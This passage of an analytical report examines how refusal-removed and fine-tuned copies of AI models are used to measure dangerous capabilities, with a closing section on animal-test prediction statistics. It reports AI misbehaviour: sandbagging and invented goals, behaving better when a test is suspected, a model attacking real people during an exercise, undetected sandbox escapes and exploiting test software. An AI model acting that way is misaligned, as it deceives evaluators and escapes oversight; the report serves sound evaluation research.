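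If the original model succeeds at a task once in 256 attempts, its usefulness depends partly on whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded. Someone attacking a computer can run each attempt and keep the one that works, but someone growing a virus can't carry out 256 sets of instructions to find the right one. For the person growing a virus, a fine-tuned copy that succeeds every time would greatly overstate what the original offers, even if the fine-tuning taught it nothing new.

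### Controls for a capability test

To overturn the presumption that the original model shares its copy's dangerous abilities, a developer needs evidence that fine-tuning taught the copy those abilities. The developer could get some of this evidence by adding controls to the test.

One check is to give the same training to a comparison model known to lack the ability. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the copy solved 15 more than the original did with the best known prompt. If the comparison model also gained about 15 tasks, the training could plausibly have taught the copy all 15. If it gained only one, the original probably already had most of the ability.

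The comparison model should be about as capable as the original in other ways, or it may gain less simply because it learns more slowly. Such models are hard to find, but developers can make them. In the *Deep Ignorance* study, for example, researchers filtered text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data, so the knowledge was absent rather than hidden.

As another control, the developer can train a second copy on an unrelated subject, with the same number of examples, answer format and settings. If this copy's score on the dangerous task rises as much as the first copy's, the dangerous examples probably taught nothing specific. If it rises less, the gap could be newly taught ability or hidden ability that only the dangerous examples revealed. A developer who assumed the whole gap was taught would wrongly clear a model like Oak, which was sandbagging only on hacking.

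The developer can also plot the copy's score against the amount of training, for example after one, three, ten and a hundred examples, and with different fractions of the adapter. An early jump suggests that the training revealed an ability, while a slow climb suggests that it taught one. The curve is most useful alongside the same curve for the comparison model. For example, a model that had never been able to play noughts and crosses would also jump to nearly 100% after one demonstration, so the copy's jump would not be evidence that it already had the ability.

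## How removing refusals changes the copy in other ways

Training a copy to comply with every request may change how the copy behaves even if it adds little skill. The copy might agree with claims the original would dispute, or pursue a goal the original would ignore. This matters because a developer may use the same copy to measure both *skill* (what the model can do when it tries) and *inclination* (what it chooses to do).

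Researchers had paid little attention to these side effects before *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, which examined five existing copies. Three were helpful-only versions of Claude models, and two were versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One of the Qwen copies was "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed its refusals by editing the weights directly instead of training it.

| Copy | Original | Main faults |
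|---|---|---|
| Jinx-32B | Qwen3-32B | Often badly misaligned; supports users' delusions; regrets harmful answers |
| Abliterated Qwen | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Somewhat misaligned; supports delusions |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Occasionally misaligned; supports delusions |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Often refuses harmful requests; regrets complying |
| Helpful-only Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Sometimes refuses; supports delusions; sandbags more than the original when given a goal |

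Researchers often use a set of eight questions to check whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developer did not intend. Jinx's answers to these questions included suggestions of crimes to users and wishes for world domination. The copy of Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and most of those expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help people more. Most of the copies also kept helping with harmful requests when instructed to refuse, although they could follow other instructions.

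The study concludes that faults like these would usually rule out a helpful-only model as a serious substitute for an ordinary assistant. The copy has to do less in a capability test, and some of the faults hardly affect the test.

### Effects on a capability score

A copy that still refuses will score too low, but the developer can count the refusals. Bad answers that replace refusals are harder to notice. When asked about subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, the original Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with reasoning switched on, refused 21% of the questions and gave the party's view on 72.5%. The abliterated copy refused none and gave the party's view on 96.5%. A developer who measured only refusals would have concluded that the editing had worked perfectly. Cedar and Oak, the sandbagging models in the auditing games, also kept answering badly after training had removed their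 refusals.

A copy that supports delusions might do worse in tests where it advises a person. Suppose a novice blames a failed experiment on the wrong ingredient. The original might correct the mistake, while the copy might agree and mislead the novice further. Multiple-choice questions would not reveal this difference.

Jinx and the copy of Sonnet 4.5 often disowned a harmful answer when a user questioned them afterwards. A copy that does this halfway through a task lasting several hours might abandon work it could have finished.

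Testers can still use a copy that ignores instructions to refuse to measure skill, but they can't use it to test whether such an instruction would protect the deployed model, because the copy's failure to refuse would make the safeguard look weaker than it is.

To test for sandbagging, the researchers gave the models simple arithmetic and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in their instructions. The copy of Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than its original, and in its written reasoning, it put the goal ahead of accuracy. The other copies sandbagged about as much as their originals, or less. Most capability tests don't set up such a conflict on purpose. But an agent working through a long task usually has a goal and a folder of documents, so one could arise by accident and lower the score.

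Removing refusals can also lower a model's score while leaving its knowledge intact. Another researcher, responding to the study, described an abliterated model that had become more likely to repeat popular falsehoods on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A simple classifier could still identify the true answers from the model's internal signals. The usual check for damage, which compares the word probabilities of the copy and the original, did not detect the change. Mixing mathematics problems into compliance training may also fail to protect skills as different from mathematics as biology or hacking.

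### Why compliance training has side effects

Fine-tuning of any kind might have caused these faults, and nobody has published how most of the existing copies were made. The researchers therefore trained their own copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests. These copies developed many of the same faults, and their misalignment generally increased as training went on.

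For comparison, the researchers repeated the supervised part of the training with the same amount of harmless data in place of the compliance examples. The resulting models rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no serious misalignment, so the content of the compliance examples seems to be responsible. The comparison did not cover the reinforcement learning that followed, which could have added other side effects.

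Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that narrow fine-tuning often changes unrelated behaviour, and they offer a geometric theory of why. So finding that a copy's weights have changed very little is only weak evidence that its inclinations are the same.

The choice of training answers also affects how misaligned the copy becomes. In a brief experiment, the helpful-only researchers trained one Qwen model on three sets of answers to the same requests, each from a different source, and the amount of misalignment varied with the source. The researcher who had spent a week on similar experiments reported that copies trained on eager, obedient answers became much more misaligned than copies trained on neutral ones. Two teams could therefore make helpful-only copies of the same model that are equally capable but have quite different inclinations.

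Some developers might add capability-specific training to a copy that already complies with every request. OpenAI found that rewarding its o3-mini model for wrong information or insecure code made it misaligned in unrelated conversations, and that the effect was strongest in a helpful-only version. This is less worrying for capability tests because they reward good answers, and OpenAI found that fine-tuning on correct answers did not cause this misalignment.

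Starting from a model with no safety training doesn't avoid the side effects. In the helpful-only study, researchers took several models straight from pre-training and taught them to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics. Some still often refused harmful requests, presumably because they had learned from their pre-training text how an assistant is supposed to behave. This fits Anthropic's report that its snapshot of Mythos 5.1 refused a few biology tasks. Compliance training also tended to make these models more misaligned than it made finished assistants.

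### Giving the copy a consistent character

The regretful copies seemed to have learned to comply without learning compliance as part of their character. The researchers tried to fix this by writing a constitution, a document describing a coherent helpful-only character. They trained some copies on questions about the constitution, and others on both those questions and synthetic documents based on it.

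Documents of this kind can have a large effect on a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on.

In the helpful-only study, character training reduced misalignment and regret, made the copies better at refusing when instructed to, and made the Qwen copies less censored. The copies still often supported delusions, even though some of the training was meant to stop this. They also showed less concern for users. When someone mentioned a bereavement and then asked an unrelated question, the original Haiku expressed sympathy first, while many helpful-only copies only answered the question.

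The copies trained on synthetic documents had the most consistent character, but they also sandbagged much more than the originals or the other copies. They reasoned openly that completing the arithmetic would interfere with their goal. Occasionally they reasoned this way without having been given a goal, and made one up, such as getting deployed. The copy with the most consistent character may therefore be the wrong choice for a capability test. A developer could run the sandbagging test on each candidate copy first, and would have a good chance of catching the problem as long as the models still write such reasoning down.

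### When only one of the two suspects a test

The original Opus 4.5 often avoided sandbagging because it recognised the arithmetic exercise as a test and rejected the whole set-up, while the copy took the set-up at face value. The tests therefore show how the original behaves when it thinks someone is checking it for sandbagging and how the copy behaves when the goal and the threat seem real, but not what the original would do if it believed the threat.

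Newer models very often suspect that they are being tested. In one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In Anthropic's audits, which counted this awareness only when it shaped a choice, the figure for the same model was 43%. For earlier models, cheema gives equivalent figures of 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. AISI's figure is higher partly because it also counts runs in which the model wondered whether it was in a test and then carried on as before.

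Models don't always disclose this awareness in their written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that awareness may be more common than the company believes and lists this as a limitation of its risk assessment.

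Awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it illustrates how a comparison with a copy could go wrong. If a helpful-only copy of Fable 5.2 ignored the line and cheated in 34% of runs with it, the difference from the original's 7% would look like damage from the fine-tuning, even though the original cheats just as often without the line.

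Similarly, Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. An original model may therefore behave well in a test because it is aware of being tested.

A model can also behave harmfully while believing that nothing is real. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour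 as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated.

Later models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated.

A developer comparing the inclinations of a copy and its original should run both models with and without signs that they are being tested, and compare results only where both seem to have understood the situation the same way. This matters less for capability scores, because a model that is trying its best has no reason to do worse when it notices a test. It does matter if the model might be sandbagging.

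### Sound evidence of skill, poor evidence of inclination

One UK AISI experiment shows how much a model's success rate can depend on its willingness to try. The researchers asked a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. 凤凰网科技 reports that the model refused in 64% of all runs. When it did try in the least protected sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of runs there.

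The 45% is the better measure of skill, because the 16% also depends on willingness. A helpful-only copy could give a better measure than the 45% by attempting the runs that the original refused, which may be harder or easier than the ones it accepted. But the developer couldn't use the copy to measure how often the original refuses, because the copy's training was designed to change that rate.

How useful a copy is depends on what the developer wants to estimate. A well-made copy is useful for estimating the most the original could do when prompted, because someone who finds a prompt that gets past its refusals will benefit from its skill whatever its inclinations. Performance in ordinary use also depends on refusals, which the developer has to measure on the original. Performance on unforeseen inputs is the hardest to estimate from a copy, because it concerns what the original would do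 unasked. If a helpful-only copy misbehaves on an odd combination of documents, the compliance training may have caused it. The training could also have removed the reaction the developer was looking for, so the original might misbehave even where the copy behaves well.

Some scores depend on a model's behavior as well as its skill, so testing a helpful-only copy can misjudge the original's skill too. When a program grades a long task, a copy that is more willing than the original to exploit a flaw in the grading will score higher without being more skilled. A copy that expresses regret and abandons the task will score lower. Developers can correct for both problems by reading the transcripts of a sample of runs, discarding successes that came from cheating, and repeating the runs that the copy abandoned.

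## Developers' tests of fine-tuned copies before release

Before releasing gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI made both kinds of fine-tuned copy: one that complied with every request, and others trained on dangerous subjects. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which focused on the larger model. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That figure is of little use once anyone can retrain the model, so OpenAI tried to make its copies as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

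### An attacker with millions of dollars

The researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist training data and has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning. This attacker could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, which would pay for a lot of extra training but not for training a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI played the attacker, using its own most effective reinforcement learning methods and running the model at its highest reasoning setting.

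To make the helpful-only copy, the researchers rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the copy kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. For the biology copy, they combined this reward with training on biology tasks and web browsing. They trained the cybersecurity copy on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text.

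They trained on the easier challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They used a third set to decide when to stop training, which avoided the auditing game's bias towards lucky results. They also blocked websites that contained solutions, and saw no cheating with the browser.

Scores changed most on a set of long-answer questions about the stages of making a biological threat. The original scored 0 because it refused them all, while the tuned copy scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology copy's improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browser, so the change doesn't show how much an attacker could teach the model. The original probably had much of this ability already, which its score of 0 did not measure.

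The copy fell short on other biology tests. It stayed below the expert baseline of 54% at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had built training data specifically to address that weakness.

The cybersecurity copy did slightly better than the original on professional challenges, but the difference was within the error bars. In five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes several linked steps, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. The researchers also tried supervised training on a stronger model's solutions and two ways of sampling several attempts and choosing among them, but none of these added more than four percentage points.

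The original model never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The copy usually ignored its browser, and the browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of the copy's failures had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow operations or giving up on promising approaches too early.

An attacker could also keep trying. The researchers fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, so they adjusted the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, by replacing *k* with *k*^α, where an α below 1 makes each extra attempt count for less. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers might manage 367 attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system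 probably couldn't.

### What the gpt-oss scores estimate

Because the weights are public, the main target quantity is the fine-tuning ceiling, and a copy tuned by a strong imagined attacker is the right thing to test. The danger is that the score is too low, and Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why it might be:

- The training data were fairly small and left gaps. They included many cryptography challenges, for example, but no real, previously unknown software flaws.
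- The copies used simple tools, while other researchers have had better results from systems that divide a task among several agents.
- OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker might put it back.

Some evidence on the last point comes from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut back in the same way. After OpenAI gave it the same refusal-removing training, the two models did about equally well on biology, which suggests that an attacker would get no quick gain from restoring the data. The other two gaps are harder to dismiss, and they grow with time because people can keep downloading the weights and applying newer methods than those OpenAI tested in 2025.

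OpenAI compared the copy's scores with those of o3, an earlier model it had judged to be below its High threshold, the level at which a model could significantly help a novice create a known biological threat. The copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. The two scored about the same on average on outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. The argument that the copy was also below the threshold therefore depends on how far below it o3 was, which these scores do not show. By then OpenAI was treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

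The researchers also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. They compared it with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not fine-tune those three. The comparison therefore underestimates the other models and exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds. This does not undermine their conclusion that gpt-oss adds little, because correcting the error would make the addition look smaller.

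Wallace and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, between the original gpt-oss without a browser and the other untuned models. On most biology tests, at least one rival scored about as well. Fine-tuned copies of these models might still score differently, since models with the same score can respond very differently to further training. Wallace and colleagues also warn that if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, open models could pass a dangerous level through a series of releases that each seem to add little risk.

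The study is less informative about the other three quantities. In cybersecurity, the original did nearly as well as its tuned copy, so the copy's score is probably close to the best that prompting could get from the original with those tools. On the threat questions, the original scored 0, which is the relevant figure for ordinary use, at least until somebody removes the refusals. The tests were not designed to measure what gpt-oss might do unasked on an unforeseen input.

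### Counting refusals instead of training them away

Developers that keep their weights secret mostly want to know what a user could get by prompting, and refusals make that harder to measure. One solution that needs no fine-tuned copy is to report two scores. On four biology tests linked to its High threshold, OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra one score that counts refusals as wrong and another that counts them as correct.

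| Biology test | Refusals marked wrong | Refusals marked right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Scoring refusals differently changes the outcome on only one test, the multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge, so a helpful-only copy would be most useful there. On published protocols, Astra stays below the threshold even if every refused question is counted as correct, so a copy that only stopped refusing could hardly change the result.

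Marking refusals as correct gives an upper limit on the model's capability only if the model answered the other questions as well as it could. The limit can be too low if the model was sandbagging, was poorly prompted, or gave a bad answer instead of refusing.

Testers can also leave refused questions out of the score. On the multiple-choice test, Astra answered 44 of the 60 questions and got 38 of those right (86%). But the refused questions may be harder or easier than the answered ones. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and found that, with refusals left out, it beat most earlier models on questions about dangerous pathogens. One of the two models that scored higher was Claude Opus 4, which had refused more than 90% of the test. Its high score on the less than 10% it answered is weak evidence of how it would do on the rest.

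Refusals can also be hard to recognise. On one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 refused in every run but still earned points, because after offering a safer alternative it included much of what the original task required. Testers who drop these runs lose evidence of the model's skill, but marking them fully correct would credit it with work it may not have been able to finish. Testers avoid this problem when they use a copy that attempts the task without refusing.

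### Copies and originals side by side

OpenAI did train a helpful-only copy of Astra to test against its Critical threshold in biology, which concerns much more advanced help, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI had deliberately trained the original to refuse in many of these areas. It gives scores for both models on four tests.

| Prediction task | Original | Helpful-only copy | Threshold | Better score |
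|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 | Original |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 | Copy |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 | Copy |
| Which designed proteins bind to a target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% | Neither |

None of the differences moves a result across a threshold, and they are about as small as the differences between one released model and the next. On the coronavirus test, for example, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.43, which is between the scores of Astra and its copy. For the human-protein test, OpenAI put the higher of the two scores in its summary table. That makes sense for a developer seeking an upper limit, because success by either model is some evidence that the original has the ability.

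The protein-binding result is the oddest, because Astra scored 0 on a test where GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and generally weaker model, had scored 7.6%. An unexpected fall like this is one of the signs of sandbagging that Clymer suggests looking for. Refusals are an unlikely explanation, since the helpful-only copy also scored 0. However, the test itself had problems, and OpenAI is retiring it. Some earlier checkpoints of Astra had used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many of the proteins bound to the target.

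These pairs come from tasks that both models could attempt, and the contrast is much starker when the original refuses. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares OpenAI's launch candidate with a helpful-only version of the same checkpoint. One task tests whether an agent can get genetic sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use. The launch candidate refused outright, while the copy set a record, usually succeeding with a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. One safeguard therefore worked under test conditions, and the copy's score shows what a user might gain by getting around it.

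Anthropic has also used helpful-only copies to test whether a model could run a covert influence campaign. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the copy fell well short of being able to run such a campaign by itself, and that the fully trained model refused. The copy of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, a copy of that model with reduced safety training was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 at the same task.

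All these copies of closed models are helpful-only. gpt-oss is the only model here for which the developer went on to train copies on the dangerous subjects themselves. A high score from a helpful-only copy is useful evidence of what the original can do, but a low score still needs an argument that the model was not sandbagging, as two models in the auditing game were. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1's work inside the company, but a model might behave differently in a test of dangerous skills.

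### Which version of the model

A copy is easiest to compare with the released model when both come from the same checkpoint, as in SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Any difference in their scores then comes from the training that removed refusals, or from chance. But the copy often comes from a different checkpoint. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss whose capabilities were similar to the released model's, and they caution that its scores are not exactly comparable with those OpenAI published for the release.

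The gap between the tested and released versions can be wider in outside tests, because evaluators need access before a model is finished. METR (2026) published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the day Anthropic released the model, but the observations dated from September 23, about seven weeks earlier. In another report, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early". METR judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, and further training would probably not undo that finding. But METR also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. A conclusion that a model can't do something is less secure when it comes from an early version.

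Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives two conflicting accounts of which version the company tested. In its summary of the risk evaluations, Anthropic says it ran all of them on the final snapshot. In the next section, it says several scores from red teaming, trials with human participants and automated tests of help with known weapons come from the earlier helpful-only snapshot, which it calls representative. The second account is more detailed and probably correct.

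Whether the mismatch matters depends on the conclusion drawn from the tests. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with known biological and chemical weapons, a level it calls CB-1, so that decision would be the same even if the copy's scores were a little too low.

A model reaches the next level, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short, citing weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Some of the evidence for these faults comes from red teaming with the helpful-only copy. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the ordinary model, but acknowledges that they may be more pronounced in the copy. That would fit the finding that compliance training can make a model too ready to agree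 with its user. So part of the case that the ordinary model falls short of CB-2 may rest on weaknesses that are exaggerated in the copy.

A developer could estimate the effect of testing an early snapshot by giving the snapshot and the released model some questions that neither refuses. Suppose the early helpful-only snapshot scores 70% on ordinary biology questions and the released model scores 76%. If the snapshot scores 58% on dangerous questions, the developer might add about six points, assuming that whatever lowered its score on ordinary questions lowered its score on dangerous ones equally. This correction is rough because later training can improve performance in some subjects more than others. To separate the effect of missing training from the effect of removing refusals, the developer would also have to test the early snapshot as it was before the compliance training, if that version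 exists.

### What developers commit to

The developers' policies define dangerous levels by what a model can do. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it "has the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. This definition is closest to the prompted ceiling, so a low score in ordinary use would not be enough to show that a model is below the level.

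The policy commits Anthropic to testing regularly against its thresholds and publishing the results. The company generally tests several snapshots during training, then bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. A trend can expose a single misleading score, but it helps less when every score comes from the same kind of copy, because a fault in the method could lower them all. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document, sets out how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under it, outside evaluators may test versions with safety training, without it, or both.

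OpenAI sets numerical benchmarks for most of its biology tests, although several of the newer ones are preliminary and draw on a survey of 14 outside experts. Its conclusion about Astra also rests on red teaming and other outside tests. Anthropic sets benchmarks for some tests too, but it weighs many kinds of evidence to reach its decision on new weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the newer Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher score would have changed Anthropic's decision. Without an answer, outsiders can't work out how large an error in a copy's score would have to be to change that decision.

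### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test and report two versions of every leading model. The first has no safeguards and refuses nothing, and the second has the safeguards that users will meet. Either result can mislead without the other. A model that refuses every dangerous request may look safe until somebody finds a way round its refusals. A model that complies with them may be harmless if it has no dangerous skill to offer. The two results together suggest different decisions:

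| | Released version reliably refuses | Released version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Version without safeguards shows no dangerous ability** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before a stronger model arrives |
| **Version without safeguards shows dangerous ability** | Restricted access may be safe if the weights stay secret | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

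Bowen and colleagues surveyed the industry and found that companies rarely tested both versions. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards, even though customers could fine-tune the model without restrictions on their data. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous knowledge, but had not said how often they refused or reported the same tests on the released models. Meta had published one sentence on whether Llama 3.1 could help people make weapons, without saying which version it meant. OpenAI provided the best example, with detailed comparisons of several versions of o1. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to models with safeguards. The paired results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show that practice has since improved in at least some cases.

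The top row of the table is right only if the low score can be trusted. Helpful-only copies of Cedar and Oak, the sandbagging models, would have fallen in that row and seemed safe to release with open weights. Bowen and colleagues recognise that testers can't always bring out everything a model can do, and they describe a result of "no dangerous ability" as a lower limit on the risk. Publishing weights is hard to reverse, so developers have a reason to tune a copy on the dangerous tasks as well, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

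A second difficulty is that the version without safeguards may not exist. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same stage, so no version has all the skills and none of the refusals. They then have to make a helpful-only copy for the test. Bowen and colleagues say that such a copy should do at least as well as the released model on uncontroversial subjects, where neither refuses. Developers can use this comparison to check whether the extra training damaged the copy, and they could publish the result alongside the dangerous-capability scores.

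Without that check, evaluators can't attribute the difference between two scores to the safeguards. Astra outscored its copy on the human-protein test. If the safeguards caused that difference, then training the model to refuse must have made it better at predicting the effects of mutations. Chance or damage to the copy is a more likely explanation, and either could also distort a comparison in which the copy scores higher.

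Bowen and colleagues want the law to require both sets of results, with the details going to approved government bodies where publishing them would be unsafe. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, did not explicitly call for both, but the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice did. Under that draft, developers were to compare a model's assessed risk with and without its safeguards, and to test what the model can do separately from what it tends to do. Such a rule doesn't specify how to construct the version without safeguards, so two companies could satisfy it with copies of very different quality.

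## How well animal tests have predicted harm in people

Toxicologists have tested drugs on animals for long enough to compare the results with what later happened to people. Drug companies have the best records, because in a clinical trial they control the dose and examine each volunteer for harm. Researchers can use these records to measure how well animal tests predict harm in people, but their results vary a great deal depending on which drugs and harms they count.

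### Starting from harm in people

For *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (2000), Olson, Betton and colleagues asked 12 drug companies to list significant harms seen in their human trials of new drugs. A harm counted as significant if it had ended a drug's development, limited the dose, made doctors monitor drug levels or restricted who could take the drug. The companies reported 221 such harms from 150 drugs. Their toxicologists then reviewed the animal studies and counted a match if the drug had damaged the same organ in animals.

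About 70% of the harms had a match in the animal tests. Of all the harms, 36% appeared in both a rodent and a non-rodent, 27% only in the non-rodent (usually a dog), and 7% only in the rodent. Harms to the blood, gut and heart matched most often, and harms to the skin least often.

The figure can be very different for other harms. Olson and colleagues cite two reviews of drugs that companies withdrew from sale because of severe side effects. Animal studies could have predicted 4 of 24 harms in one review and 6 of 114 in the other. Most of these reactions were very rare and unrelated to dose. A study of a few dozen healthy animals will probably miss a reaction that is too rare to show up in a clinical trial.

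The 70% figure is the share of harms in people that animals had shown earlier, so a test that came out positive for every drug would have matched all 221 harms. A company deciding whether to start a human trial has to predict in the other direction, from animals to people. It also needs to know how often animals show harms that people don't, and Olson and colleagues acknowledged that they had no data on this. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* criticises later writers who cited the study as proof that animal tests predict human harm.

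### Working through the counts

Monticello and colleagues (2017), in *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*, collected both kinds of result for 182 drugs. They compared animal studies with phase I trials, the first and smallest trials in people. The table converts their percentages into approximate counts per 1,000 comparisons, each covering one drug and one organ system.

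| | Harm in people | No harm in people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm in animals** | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| **No harm in animals** | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four common measures come from these counts:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of human harms that animals also showed: 96 of 200, or 48%.
- *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases in which animals showed no harm either: 672 of 800, or 84%.
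- *Positive predictive value* is the chance of harm in people after harm in animals: 96 of 224, or 43%.
- *Negative predictive value* is the chance of no harm in people after no harm in animals: 672 of 776, or 87%. Monticello and colleagues reported 86%.

Results in animals and people agree in 768 of the 1,000 comparisons. Someone who ignored the animal results and always predicted no harm would be right in 800, but would miss all 200 harms. The rate of agreement is therefore a poor measure of whether a test is useful.

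*Likelihood ratios* measure how much a test result should change the odds. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.48 / 0.16 = 3. Before the animal test, the odds of harm are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Harm in animals multiplies those odds by 3, to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. The inverse negative likelihood ratio is specificity divided by (1 − sensitivity), here 0.84 / 0.52 = 1.6. A clean animal result multiplies the odds of safety by 1.6, from 4 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. A result with a ratio of 1 gives no information, and toxicologists generally call a ratio above 10 strong.

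Monticello and colleagues concluded that a clean result in animals strongly predicts a clean result in people. In the trials they studied, 86% of clean animal results were followed by clean results in people, but the chance of safety was already about 80% without the animal test. A clean animal result therefore lowered the chance of harm from 20% to about 13%, which is useful but a much smaller improvement than the 86% figure suggests.

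### The dispute over clean results

Bailey, Thew and Balls had already made this criticism of predictive values in *An Analysis of the Use of Dogs in Predicting Human Toxicology* (2013). They worked for two organisations that oppose or seek to replace animal experiments. They analysed 2,366 drugs using likelihood ratios and found that harm in dogs was informative, with a median ratio of about 28, although the ratio ranged from 4.7 to 549 for different kinds of harm. The median ratio for a clean result was only 1.11. If researchers believed that a drug had a 70% chance of being safe, a clean test in dogs would raise this to 72%. Because a clean result allows a drug to go on to human trials, Bailey and colleagues concluded that companies could not justify the tests.

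Chris Magee, writing for a group that defends animal research, replied in *Understanding drug prediction* with predictive values from the same data. Dogs had a positive predictive value of 70% and a negative predictive value of 94%. The figures for mice, rats and rabbits were all above 90%. Magee accused the critics of choosing an unusual statistic because the usual one contradicted them.
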